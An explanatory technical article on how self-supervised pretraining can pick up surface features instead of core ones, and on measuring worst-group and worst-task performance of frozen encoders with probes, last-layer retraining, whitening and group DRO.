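# Feature bias in self-supervised pretraining and worst-case downstream performance

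## How an encoder can solve its training task and fail the task that matters

Self-supervised pretraining trains a neural network on unlabelled data. Labels are expensive, especially when only an expert can supply them, while raw images and text cost almost nothing. Engineers therefore train the network on a pretext task, whose answers come from the data itself, such as predicting a hidden word or working out which way up a rotated photograph was. The purpose of this task is to train the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a vector of numbers (its representation, or embedding). Engineers then reuse the encoder on a downstream task, such as identifying the species of a bird or the type of tissue on a microscope slide.

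Two methods are common for reusing a pretrained encoder. A linear probe freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on its output vector, so the probe's accuracy reflects what a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates can recover. Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder on labelled downstream examples, and with enough of them it can repair a poor representation. A probe leaves the representation unchanged, so it is better for finding out what pretraining did.

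A low pretext loss shows that the encoder has learned features that solve the pretext task, but those features may not help with the downstream task. In *Towards Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Stuhr (2023) calls this problem "objective function mismatch". When it occurs, pretraining can lower downstream performance.

### The main families of pretext task

*Lifelong Representations* (2026), a survey of self-supervised vision models, sorts current objectives into contrastive, non-contrastive and masked ones. A coarser split is more useful for predicting which features an encoder will pick up. It separates losses that compare the network's output with the input itself from losses that compare it with another representation.

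A reconstruction objective trains a network to restore a corrupted input. The encoder $E$ turns the corrupted copy $\tau(x)$ into a vector, a decoder $D$ turns the vector back into an input, and training minimises the average of $\|x - D(E(\tau(x)))\|^2$. The masked autoencoder, a well-known version for images, hides about 75% of each picture. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) call this fraction crucial in their review chapter *Machine Learning*.

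A joint-embedding objective trains an encoder to give similar representations to two views of the same input, without reconstructing its pixels. The views are copies randomly altered by augmentations such as cropping or recolouring. The encoder could meet this objective uselessly by mapping every input to the same vector, so each method needs some protection against this collapse. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) explains that contrastive losses push the representations of different inputs apart, while other methods get a similar effect from the architecture.

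Masked-word prediction trains a model to recover words removed from a text, such as "spiral" in "The Milky Way is a ___ galaxy". Next-word prediction trains it to continue the text. Both tasks restore missing input, as image reconstruction does, but Duarte and colleagues point out that a word carries meaning while a single pixel carries almost none. A model can still often guess a word from a memorised phrase or from the topic, and *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) notes that the loss falls as soon as the model captures one such cue, even if it has learned nothing deeper.

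### Core and surface features

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) uses the standard example of telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. The bird's appearance is a core feature because it determines the label. The background is a surface feature because a network can extract it easily and usually predict the label from it, even though it doesn't determine the label. (Much of the literature calls a surface feature a "shortcut" once a network relies on it.) A classifier that relies on the background scores well on average but badly on waterbirds standing on land, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and background where the classifier does worst.

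Which features of a photograph matter depends on the downstream task. Someone who wants to identify habitats from bird photographs needs the background and can ignore the bird. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* that for any cue one might want to remove, one can think of a task that depends on it. Watermarks, for example, interfere with recognising dogs, but a model trained to detect watermarks needs them.

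*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) defines a feature $V$ as core if, for every pair of inputs, $V(x_i) = V(x_j)$ exactly when $Y(x_i) = Y(x_j)$, where $Y$ is the true label. Which feature is core therefore depends on $Y$. Pretraining usually happens before anyone has fixed $Y$, so a pretext loss cannot distinguish core features from surface ones. Whoever picks the loss, the augmentations and the dataset decides which features to treat as core, knowingly or not.

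### What went wrong with early pretext tasks

In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) cut pairs of neighbouring patches out of photographs and trained a network to classify which of eight positions the second patch held relative to the first. They hoped the task would require recognising objects and their parts. They also expected simpler cues to be available, so they left a gap of half a patch to keep lines and textures from running straight from one patch into the next, and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

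The network could also use a cue that Doersch and colleagues had not anticipated. A camera lens focuses different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras one colour channel, commonly green, is shrunk towards the centre of the image. The colour fringes in a patch therefore indicate its position relative to the lens, and the relative position of two patches can be calculated from their absolute positions. To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a separate network to predict a patch's absolute coordinates. On the best 10% of images its error was .255, compared with .371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the green-magenta component of the colours raised the error to .321. Selecting the best 10% of images makes any predictor look better, so the comparison between .255 and .321 is more informative, and it shows that the cue is real and strong in a minority of photographs.

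With the colours treated, pretraining raised the score on a standard object-detection benchmark from 39.8 to about 46. This result doesn't show how much such a cue can harm downstream performance, and a planted cue gives a cleaner test. Minderer and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the rotation task, in which the network classifies whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. After pretraining on clean images, a linear probe identified the classes with 81.8% accuracy. Adding a small arrow near the corner of each training image reduced accuracy to 17.8%, and shifting the colour channels slightly, to imitate a lens fault, reduced it to 19.3%. Guessing gives 10%. The photographs still showed the objects, but the network could solve the rotation task using the arrow alone.

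Cues that make the pretext task easy do less damage in ordinary photographs. When the same researchers trained a second network to erase such cues, probe accuracy on ImageNet (1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes) rose by 1.8 to 3.7 percentage points across four pretext tasks. This gain is a fair estimate of the damage from cues that such a network can find, though the network may miss others.

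Wallace and Hariharan (2020), in *Extending and Analyzing Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains*, found a severe failure that nobody had deliberately set up. They ran several pretext tasks on 16 datasets, most of them unlike the internet photographs on which the methods were developed. One was the Kather set, which contains microscope images of colorectal tissue. The network trained to predict rotation reached 95% accuracy on that task, which is suspicious because tissue on a slide has no natural way up. A linear classifier on the encoder identified tissue types with under 60% accuracy, while the same classifier on a network with random weights reached 79%. Wallace and Hariharan concluded that these images contained a hidden cue to rotation. The encoder placed an odd assortment of images close together, which supports their conclusion, but they didn't identify the cue.

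They also proposed a test. Their idea was that a pretext task teaches something about classes only if solving it depends on class. Working out which way up an aeroplane is, for instance, takes much the same steps for every model of aeroplane, so the network has no need to tell the models apart. The test goes as follows:

1. Train the network on the pretext task using images from only half of the classes.
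2. Measure its pretext accuracy on held-out images from those classes, and again on a test set that includes all the classes.
3. Take the ratio. If accuracy holds up on unseen classes, the solution didn't depend on class, and one should expect the encoder to do poorly downstream.

The prediction held for rotation, with a strong correlation across datasets. There was no correlation for the jigsaw task (putting nine shuffled patches back in order), because jigsaw networks carried over to new classes on nearly every dataset. Low-level tricks can carry over to new classes too. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, the jigsaw network found the right arrangement 77% of the time, apparently by matching up lines, yet a linear classifier on its encoder identified only about a fifth of the characters correctly. The test can therefore detect a poor rotation encoder, but it is of little use for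 judging a jigsaw encoder. It also needs class labels, so it can't be used with purely unlabelled data.

Their bird photographs show a different kind of failure. The images that the rotation encoder placed closest together showed birds in the same pose but in completely different colours. Pose helps to predict rotation and plumage doesn't, so the encoder kept pose and largely discarded colour, and the classifier identified the species correctly only 12 to 14% of the time. This looks like feature suppression, where the representation stops depending on a feature that is present in the input. Colour was a core feature here, although it is often used as an example of a surface feature.

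### Simplicity bias

An arrow and a dog can both reveal which way is up. A network uses the arrow but not the dog, which is an example of simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to rely on the easiest feature that suffices.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied the tendency on controlled images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained standard vision networks to classify the images by one or more of these features, then fitted linear decoders to the frozen layers to see which features could still be decoded. They did the same with untrained networks for comparison. When two features both predicted the label perfectly, the trained network represented one much better than the other, with colour represented better than shape, and shape better than texture. The less well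 represented feature was sometimes harder to decode than it had been before training. The ranking also matched the untrained network, where colour was easiest to decode and texture hardest. Decoding the candidate features from an encoder before training therefore takes little compute and helps forecast the result, since the trained encoder will probably best represent whichever useful feature was easiest to decode.

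Another of their experiments tested whether a network would use an easy feature over a more reliable hard one. Each input was a string of 32 bits. The first half contained the easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the second half contained the hard one, which no linear layer can extract because it requires an exclusive-or. The hard feature's match with the label was fixed at 90%, while the easy feature's varied from 50% (useless) to 100%. The network had already switched to the easy feature by 80%, when the hard one was still more reliable. When the network wasn't using the hard feature, decoders couldn't reliably recover it from the last hidden layer, and nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones.

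Hermann and Lampinen suggest that pretraining may likewise suppress features that a downstream task needs. This is an extrapolation, because they trained their networks with labels on synthetic data, but the rotation results above fit it well. In later work, as *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) summarises it, a feature's predictivity (how well it tracks the label) and availability (how easily a network can extract it) jointly determine whether the network uses the feature.

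Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, offer a mathematical account of why a network favors the available feature and why that preference persists. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a matrix whose entry for two training examples measures how much a gradient step on one changes the network's output on the other. In a very wide network, this matrix stays nearly constant during training. Under squared error, the remaining error along its $i$-th eigenvector then shrinks as $e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue, $\eta$ the learning rate and $t$ the training time. The network therefore learns directions with large eigenvalues first.

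The eigenvalues can be calculated for a linear network on data that falls into Gaussian clusters. Cluster $k$ holds a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$. In the simplest case, the means are at right angles to one another and the direction of cluster $k$ has eigenvalue $V + \pi_k \|\mu_k\|^2$, where $V = \sum_i \pi_i \sigma_i^2$ is the average variance within clusters. In a biased dataset, the big clusters are the ones where surface feature and label agree, such as waterbirds on water. Bigger clusters have bigger eigenvalues, so the network learns those directions first.

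That much explains speed, and one might hope that longer training evens things out. It doesn't. At the optimum, the weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \|\mu_k\|}{V + \pi_k \|\mu_k\|^2}.$$

When the cluster means have length 1 and $V = 0.5$, a cluster holding 45% of the data has a weight of about 0.47 and one holding 5% has a weight of about 0.09, a ratio of five to one. When $V = 0.01$, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.98 and 0.83. So the big cluster's lasting dominance comes from both its size and the scatter within the clusters. Earlier work attributed this dominance to the tendency of classifiers to maximise their margin, the distance between examples and the decision boundary. Lim and colleagues show that the imbalance can persist even with a penalty that limits the margin.

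The proofs cover linear networks with labels. A more realistic test used a ResNet-18, a common image network, on the waterbirds dataset and a set of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour. Labels that followed the surface feature aligned with the kernel's top eigenvectors better than the true labels did. But those surface labels were identified by hand from the trained network's predictions, so this is more a consistency check than a forecast. That objection applies less to a test on handwritten digits with a planted patch, where larger patches had higher measured availability. Extending the argument to pretraining requires replacing the label with the pretext target, which seems reasonable but is not proved in this work.

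### Loss, optimiser and data

Simplicity bias has at least three possible causes: the loss, the optimiser and the data. Each calls for a different remedy.

A loss can favour surface features even at its exact minimum. Squared error on pixels counts every pixel equally, so a field of grass counts for more than a beak because it covers more pixels. Van Assel and colleagues argue that this biases reconstruction towards the features that explain most of the variation in the input. More data may not help. In the linear models they analyse, supervised learning overcomes badly chosen augmentations if it has enough examples, but self-supervised learning needs at least a minimal match between the augmentations and the irrelevant features, however many examples it gets.

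When several solutions fit about equally well, the optimiser determines which one training reaches. Li and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits and found that smaller batches, which make each gradient step noisier, reduced the reliance on colour, while adding noise to the images increased it. In their theory, gradient descent on the full dataset mainly trains the part of the network that detects the surface feature, and small batches mainly train the part that detects the core feature. The theory makes the strong assumption that the network has already split into these two parts. Still, Hermann and Lampinen ran their bit-string experiment with full-batch descent on only 256 examples, so some of that early switch at 80% may be due to the optimiser and the small sample.

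The data set the price of each feature. Marty and colleagues treat training as compression: a network behaves as if it were minimising $L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$, where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model $p$, $D(p)$ is the number of bits it wastes per label, and $N$ is the number of examples. A model that uses the core feature overtakes a simpler one that uses the surface feature once

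$$N > \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{surface}}}{D_{\text{surface}} - D_{\text{core}}}.$$

If the core model needs 1,000 extra bits and saves a tenth of a bit per example, the switch to the core feature comes at 10,000 examples. On a benchmark of coloured digits, real networks switched features in the order that this calculation predicts. But the formula applies only if the core feature predicts the training target better. Minderer's arrow is simpler than the objects and predicts the target at least as well, so the saving per example, which is the formula's denominator, is zero or negative, and no amount of such data would cause a switch to the objects.

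Which features are easy to learn also varies between datasets. Minderer and colleagues compared rotation encoders trained on ImageNet and on frames from YouTube videos. Dogs stood out as an easy cue in ImageNet, which contains many of them, while horizontal and vertical edges stood out in the YouTube frames, perhaps because many videos have black bars around them. An imbalanced dataset is not always worse than a balanced one. *When Data Imbalance Helps* argues that once a network has fully fitted the surface feature, the examples that agree with that feature stop contributing much gradient, and the few that contradict it can then dominate training. This is in tension with the linear analysis, in which the large clusters continue to dominate.

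In practice, the causes act together. Lim's eigenvalues, for example, depend on the composition of the data and take effect through the speed of gradient descent. Experimenters can separate the causes by varying the batch size with the data and loss fixed, then rebalancing the data with the optimiser fixed. If the encoder still fails to represent the core feature after both changes, the loss is the most likely cause.

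## Measuring the worst case and finding out whether a feature is missing

A pretrained encoder's worst case can be a group within one downstream task or a whole task among several. Within a task, the encoder may do well on common examples but badly on a group whose surface feature suggests the wrong label, such as waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy measures this weakness and has a standard definition. Across tasks, the encoder may classify photographs well but estimate depth badly. Measuring worst-task performance requires choosing a common scale for the tasks.

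### Worst-group accuracy

Let group $g$ contain $n_g$ test examples, and let $f(x_i)$ be the label that the encoder and its classifier together predict for input $x_i$. Then

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Here is an invented test set of 1,000 bird photographs:

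| Group | Images | Accuracy | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 700 | 98% | 686 | ±1 point |
| Landbirds on water | 150 | 80% | 120 | ±6 points |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 60% | 30 | ±14 points |
| Waterbirds on water | 100 | 92% | 92 | ±5 points |

The classifier gets 928 images right, so its average accuracy is 92.8%. The mean over groups, which counts each group equally, is 82.5%, and the worst-group accuracy is 60%. Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the test set, so they have little effect on the average. If the classifier got all 50 of them wrong, its average accuracy would still be 89.8%.

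The intervals use the normal approximation, $\pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the measured accuracy and $n$ is the number of images. For the worst group, the interval is 46% to 74%. Another encoder that scored 66% on the same group would have classified only three more birds correctly, which is weak evidence that it is better.

Taking the minimum also biases the estimate of worst-group accuracy downward. If the true accuracy is 80% in all four groups and each group has 50 test images, each measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and the lowest of the four will on average be about 74%. This happens because the minimum tends to come from a group whose accuracy was underestimated through random error. The bias grows with the number of groups and shrinks as the groups get larger. It is also small when one group is far worse than the others, because chance then rarely decides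 which group comes last. One remedy is to find the worst group on half of the test data and measure its accuracy on the other half. Collecting more images of the rare groups is better, since it reduces both the noise and the bias.

### The standard datasets

Most published figures come from a few datasets. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for instance, uses Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and coloured MNIST for its image experiments.

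Waterbirds is a composite. Its makers cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, so that the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the same four counts but attach them to the groups in reverse order.)

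CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The usual task is to classify whether the person is blond, and gender is the surface feature because blond men make up 1% of the training data. In *$A^2$*, a study of self-supervised image encoders, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) count only 180 blond men among the 19,962 test faces. An accuracy near 50% on that group has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the differences between published methods.

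MetaShift groups ordinary photographs by what appears alongside the labelled object. In the version that Rammohan and colleagues use, every training cat is indoors and every training dog outdoors, and the test set reverses the pattern. Coloured MNIST consists of handwritten digits, most of them in the colour associated with their label.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) added two tasks whose images look less like the photographs on which encoders usually train. One is to classify satellite images into 62 types of land use, with world regions as the groups. The other is to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, where most of the positive images also show a chest drain. Drains treat the condition, so a network that relies on them will miss patients who have not yet been treated.

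### Telling a missing feature from an unused one

Low worst-group accuracy can arise in two ways. The representation may lack the core feature, and fixing this requires a different encoder or further training of the current one. Or the representation may contain the feature but the classifier gives it too little weight, in which case a new classifier is enough.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when the test birds were shown against plain grey, almost the same as for a network trained on balanced backgrounds (94.7%). The network had learned what the birds looked like, but the background, when present, overrode that information.

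One can't always paint out the surface feature. Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, needs only labelled groups. For a pretrained encoder, the test goes as follows:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute its vector for every labelled example.
2. Train an ordinary linear probe on the biased training set and record its worst-group accuracy.
3. From held-out data, take every example of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group.
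4. Train a new linear layer on this balanced set. Kirichenko and colleagues did so with ten different random samples and averaged the weights, using a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
5. Compare the two layers' worst-group accuracies on the same test set.

If accuracy in the worst group rises sharply, the feature was present and the first probe wasn't using it. If it stays low, a linear layer couldn't recover the feature from the examples it had, but the feature may still be present, especially if the smallest group has 20 examples and the vector has 2,000 coordinates. An encoder with random weights is a useful baseline, since such an encoder beat a pretrained one on the tissue images in the previous section.

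Kirichenko and colleagues applied the method to networks they had first trained in the ordinary way on each biased dataset. They used the two image tasks and two text tasks. In MultiNLI, the network has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the surface feature is negation words. In CivilComments, it has to judge whether a comment is toxic, and the surface feature is mentions of particular social groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, along with published results for group DRO, a method discussed below.

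| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Despite the gain, average accuracy on Waterbirds, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The background predicts the label for most of those images, and the new layer no longer benefits from that correlation.

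These results seem to contradict Hermann and Lampinen, who couldn't reliably decode an unused hard feature from their networks. Kirichenko and colleagues tested when an unused feature can be recovered, using images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to learn, and the bottom half held the core feature. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks got every example in the worst group wrong. A last layer retrained on balanced data could still recover the core feature well when that feature was another digit or an item of clothing. It failed only when the core feature was much harder, a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit predicted the label perfectly. Recovery worked even for the photographs when the digit was right 99% of the time. So a network seems to lose a core feature when the surface feature is both far easier and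 almost never wrong. A pretext task can easily meet both conditions, as the planted arrow did for rotation.

Retraining the last layer was much less effective at reducing reliance on texture. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, a standard ImageNet network classifies it by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. A large part of the preference for texture is therefore in the earlier layers.

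All the networks in these experiments were trained on labels before their last layers were retrained. An encoder trained without labels may have learned less that a new last layer can recover. For some self-supervised encoders, a probe trained on balanced data did not fix poor performance on the worst group.

### The choice of probe

A linear probe has a simplicity bias of its own. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trace it to the penalty on large weights that almost every probe uses. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the representation along its $j$-th principal direction, and let $v_j$ be the probe's weight on that direction after rescaling every direction to the same variance. The usual penalty is then proportional to

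$$\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

If the background occupies a direction with variance 4 and the bird's shape occupies one with variance 0.04, relying on shape incurs a hundred times the penalty of relying equally on the background. The probe will therefore rely on the background even if shape is the better predictor.

Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the representation before probe training so that all directions have equal variance. On Waterbirds, it raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary probe by 13.5 percentage points without using any group labels, and also improved last-layer retraining. On MultiNLI, it made no significant difference to an ordinary probe. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense, and may even be useful for the task.

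So in the missing-or-unused test, one should try the balanced layer on both raw and whitened vectors before declaring a feature missing. Whitening needs some care with small samples because it can greatly amplify directions whose variance is close to zero. Holstege and colleagues use a variance estimate that corrects for this.

### What group DRO changes

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) is the best-known method for training a classifier with the worst group in mind. It is a supervised method that needs a group label for every training example. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while group DRO minimises

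$$\max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. In practice, the algorithm keeps raising the weight of whichever groups currently have the highest loss. (Pretraining can also minimise a largest loss, but there the maximum is over pretext tasks.)

Izmailov and colleagues tested whether group DRO teaches the network better features, as many people had assumed, by retraining the last layer of networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After last-layer retraining, it was 91.1% and 90%, so group DRO's advantage disappeared. Across six datasets, no robust training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had a balanced last layer. Retraining also failed to improve the best group DRO runs, as one would expect if group DRO had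 already found nearly the best last layer.

Newer results support the same conclusion. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), last-layer retraining beat group DRO by 0.7 to 11.2 points on all three image datasets.

The starting point did change the features. Izmailov and colleagues trained up to 78 models per dataset, with many architectures and kinds of pretraining. On every dataset except the X-rays, models with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining, and on Waterbirds and CelebA the relationship was almost perfectly linear. Average accuracy can therefore help in choosing an encoder without group labels, but the relationship holds only after retraining. Before retraining, the CelebA model with the best worst-group accuracy was not the one with the best average accuracy.

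They also found that Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy when only its last layer was retrained, so its encoder had never trained on Waterbirds images. A larger network pretrained on the 22,000-class version of ImageNet reached 94%, and training it on Waterbirds added only 0.3 points. Many of the bird species are classes in that version of ImageNet, so the encoder had already learned to recognise them.

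### Worst-group results for current encoders

Rammohan and colleagues ran both kinds of probe on DINOv2, a family of image encoders pretrained without labels. These encoders stayed frozen throughout, so the results bear directly on what self-supervised pretraining had learned. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracies in per cent were:

| DINOv2 encoder | Parameters | Ordinary probe | Balanced last layer |
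|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 72.7 | 90.4 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 84.0 | 94.0 |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 89.3 | 97.1 |
| ViT-G | 1.1 billion | 92.8 | 96.4 |

The largest encoder beats the smallest by 20 points with an ordinary probe, but by only 6 points with a balanced layer. Most of the small encoder's apparent weakness therefore came from how the probe used its features, so comparing only ordinary probes would overstate the benefit of size.

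On the cats and dogs from MetaShift, the balanced layer did worse than the ordinary probe, scoring 54.5% against 56.0% with the smallest encoder and 74.2% against 76.8% with the largest. Rammohan and colleagues had to build the balanced set from the training data, where every cat is indoors and every dog outdoors, so balancing could not break the link between animal and setting. The test works only if the balanced set contains counterexamples, such as outdoor cats, so these scores don't show that the features were missing.

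The classifier matters just as much for encoders trained on images with captions. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, can classify images without training examples by comparing each image with a written description of each class. This method had a worst-group accuracy of 46.9% on Waterbirds, while a linear probe on an OpenCLIP encoder of the same size reached 69.2%. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) covers four other frozen encoders on Waterbirds and CelebA. Their worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% with ordinary last layers, while methods designed for robustness averaged between 63% and 95%.

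*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, recognises an object among unusual companions, such as a skateboard next to a cat. Performance was measured by F1, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. On real photographs, a linear probe on a mid-sized DINOv3 encoder scored 71.8 for objects with typical companions and 63.2 for objects with atypical ones. On synthetic images, which allow stranger combinations, the scores were 63.5 and 39.6, and the gap reached 37 points when the image contained four companion objects.

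To check whether the synthetic images were simply bad, Gairola and colleagues asked people to list what they saw in an early version of the set. People's success at naming the main object was 1 point lower in scenes with companions that never occur together in the training photographs than in scenes with a lone object, while a fine-tuned DINOv3's was 31 points lower. More pretraining data doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. On real photographs, it was 9.5 points for the original CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, and 11.0 for an OpenCLIP model trained on 2 billion.

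### The limits of group labels

All of these measurements require someone to name the groups. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticises the standard benchmarks because each covers a narrow task whose surface feature is known in advance. In Waterbirds, the bird is usually in the middle of the picture, which is a second surface regularity that the four groups do not capture. Rammohan and colleagues found that cropping every image to its centre, without locating the bird, raised the worst-group accuracy of the smallest DINOv2 encoder from 72.7% to 78.7%. The cropped classifier was right on 93.1% of the 58 test images with the most central birds and 84.5% of the 58 with the least central birds. A high worst-group score rules out heavy reliance on the surface feature that defines the groups, but it is little evidence about reliance on any other surface feature.

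Gairola and colleagues offer a partial way round the problem by calculating which combinations are unusual. If $p(a)$ is the share of images that contain object $a$, and $p(a,b)$ the share that contain both $a$ and $b$, their measure of typicality is

$$\frac{\log\left[p(a,b)\,/\,p(a)\,p(b)\right]}{-\log p(a,b)}.$$

The normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) of two objects is 0 when they appear together as often as chance predicts, positive when they do so more often, and negative when they do so less often. For two objects that each appear in 10% of images and appear together in 5%, it is about 0.54. Low-scoring pairs serve as the hard groups. With this method, people don't have to guess which co-occurring objects matter, but they still need images with every object labelled. The method also can't find surface features that aren't objects, such as texture or position.

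Methods also look better when they use group labels for model selection. As Kirichenko and colleagues point out, virtually all methods in this field tune their settings on group-labelled validation data, including those that claim to train without group labels. If 20 candidate models all have a true worst-group accuracy of 60%, their errors are independent, and the validation set has 50 images in the worst group, the best of the 20 will score about 73% on validation by luck alone. A fresh test set removes that inflation, but not the benefit of using group labels to decide when to stop training. Izmailov and colleagues found that group DRO and similar methods often depend on early stopping, which they based on worst-group validation accuracy. Someone without group labels couldn't do this and should expect a worse result than the published one. A fair comparison gives every method the same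 labels, including the baseline, whose last layer could be retrained with them.

### Putting different tasks on one scale

Improving the worst group on one task can harm the encoder on others. In *BiasFlow* (2026), methods that made a celebrity-face classifier rely less on gender also lowered its accuracy on attributes that have little to do with gender. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy fell by up to 13.2 points on detecting an open mouth and up to 9.9 points on detecting black hair. Evaluating an encoder meant for many tasks therefore also requires measuring its performance on its worst task.

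Worst-case performance can't simply be the lowest score over all tasks, because different tasks use different metrics. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50% with two classes but 0.1% with a thousand. Segmentation, which labels every pixel, usually reports overlap, the area that the predicted and true regions share divided by the area that they cover together. An overlap of 55% can be excellent where an accuracy of 55% would be terrible. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions rise and fall with the true values, so it can be perfect even when every prediction is too high. The lowest score therefore mostly identifies the task with the strictest metric.

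An alternative is to measure how far an encoder falls short of the best known model on each task. Let $s_t(f)$ be the score of encoder $f$ on task $t$, $s_t^*$ the best known score, and $b_t$ the score from guessing. The scaled shortfall is

$$r_t(f) = \frac{s_t^* - s_t(f)}{s_t^* - b_t},$$

which is 0 for the best model and 1 for guessing. The worst-task figure is the largest $r_t(f)$ over the tasks. For a measure where lower is better, such as depth error, one reverses the signs first.

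Results from Izmailov and colleagues make a good test case. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in four ways. One used labels, and the other three were self-supervised joint-embedding methods: SimCLR, which is contrastive, and DINO and Barlow Twins, which avoid collapse by other means. They then trained each network on the downstream task and retrained its last layer. The task scores below are theirs, in per cent, and the last three columns are calculated from them. The X-ray score is the chance, in the worse of the two groups, that the network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. All the other scores are worst-group accuracies. "Best" means the best in the table.

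| Pretraining | Waterbirds | CelebA | Satellite | X-ray | Lowest score | Largest shortfall, points | Largest shortfall, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 94 | 88 | 44 | 73 | 44 | 1 | 4% |
| DINO | 89 | 89 | 40 | 74 | 40 | 5 | 12% |
| SimCLR | 85 | 89 | 41 | 72 | 41 | 9 | 20% |
| Barlow Twins | 88 | 87 | 45 | 68 | 45 | 6 | 25% |
| None | 56 | 86 | 28 | 69 | 28 | 38 | 86% |

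Ranked by lowest score, Barlow Twins comes first and DINO last among the pretrained networks. But every network scores lowest on the satellite task, so this ranking doesn't reflect the other three tasks. Ranked by shortfall, the network pretrained with labels is clearly the safest choice, and DINO comes next. Scaling the shortfalls swaps SimCLR and Barlow Twins, because six points matter more on the X-rays, where the range from guessing to the best network is 24 points, than on Waterbirds, where it is 44.

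The shortfall has weaknesses too. It depends on which models count as known. Izmailov and colleagues reached 50.6% on the satellite images with a newer architecture, and measuring against that figure raises the label-pretrained network's largest shortfall from 4% to at least 13%. If the best model barely beats guessing, the denominator is tiny and noise can produce a huge shortfall. The maximum over many noisy tasks also tends to be too high, for the same reason that the minimum over groups tends to be too low. Publishing the full table of scores beside the summary lets readers apply their own scale.

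### Rankings change with the task

Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, made an early systematic comparison of four pretraining methods. They rendered images of ten kinds of object, which gave them unlimited labels, and fine-tuned networks from each method on four tasks. A contrastive method that matches an image's lightness with its colours did best at classifying objects and estimating their orientation. Rotation prediction did best at segmentation, and a contrastive method that matches augmented copies of the same image did best at estimating depth.

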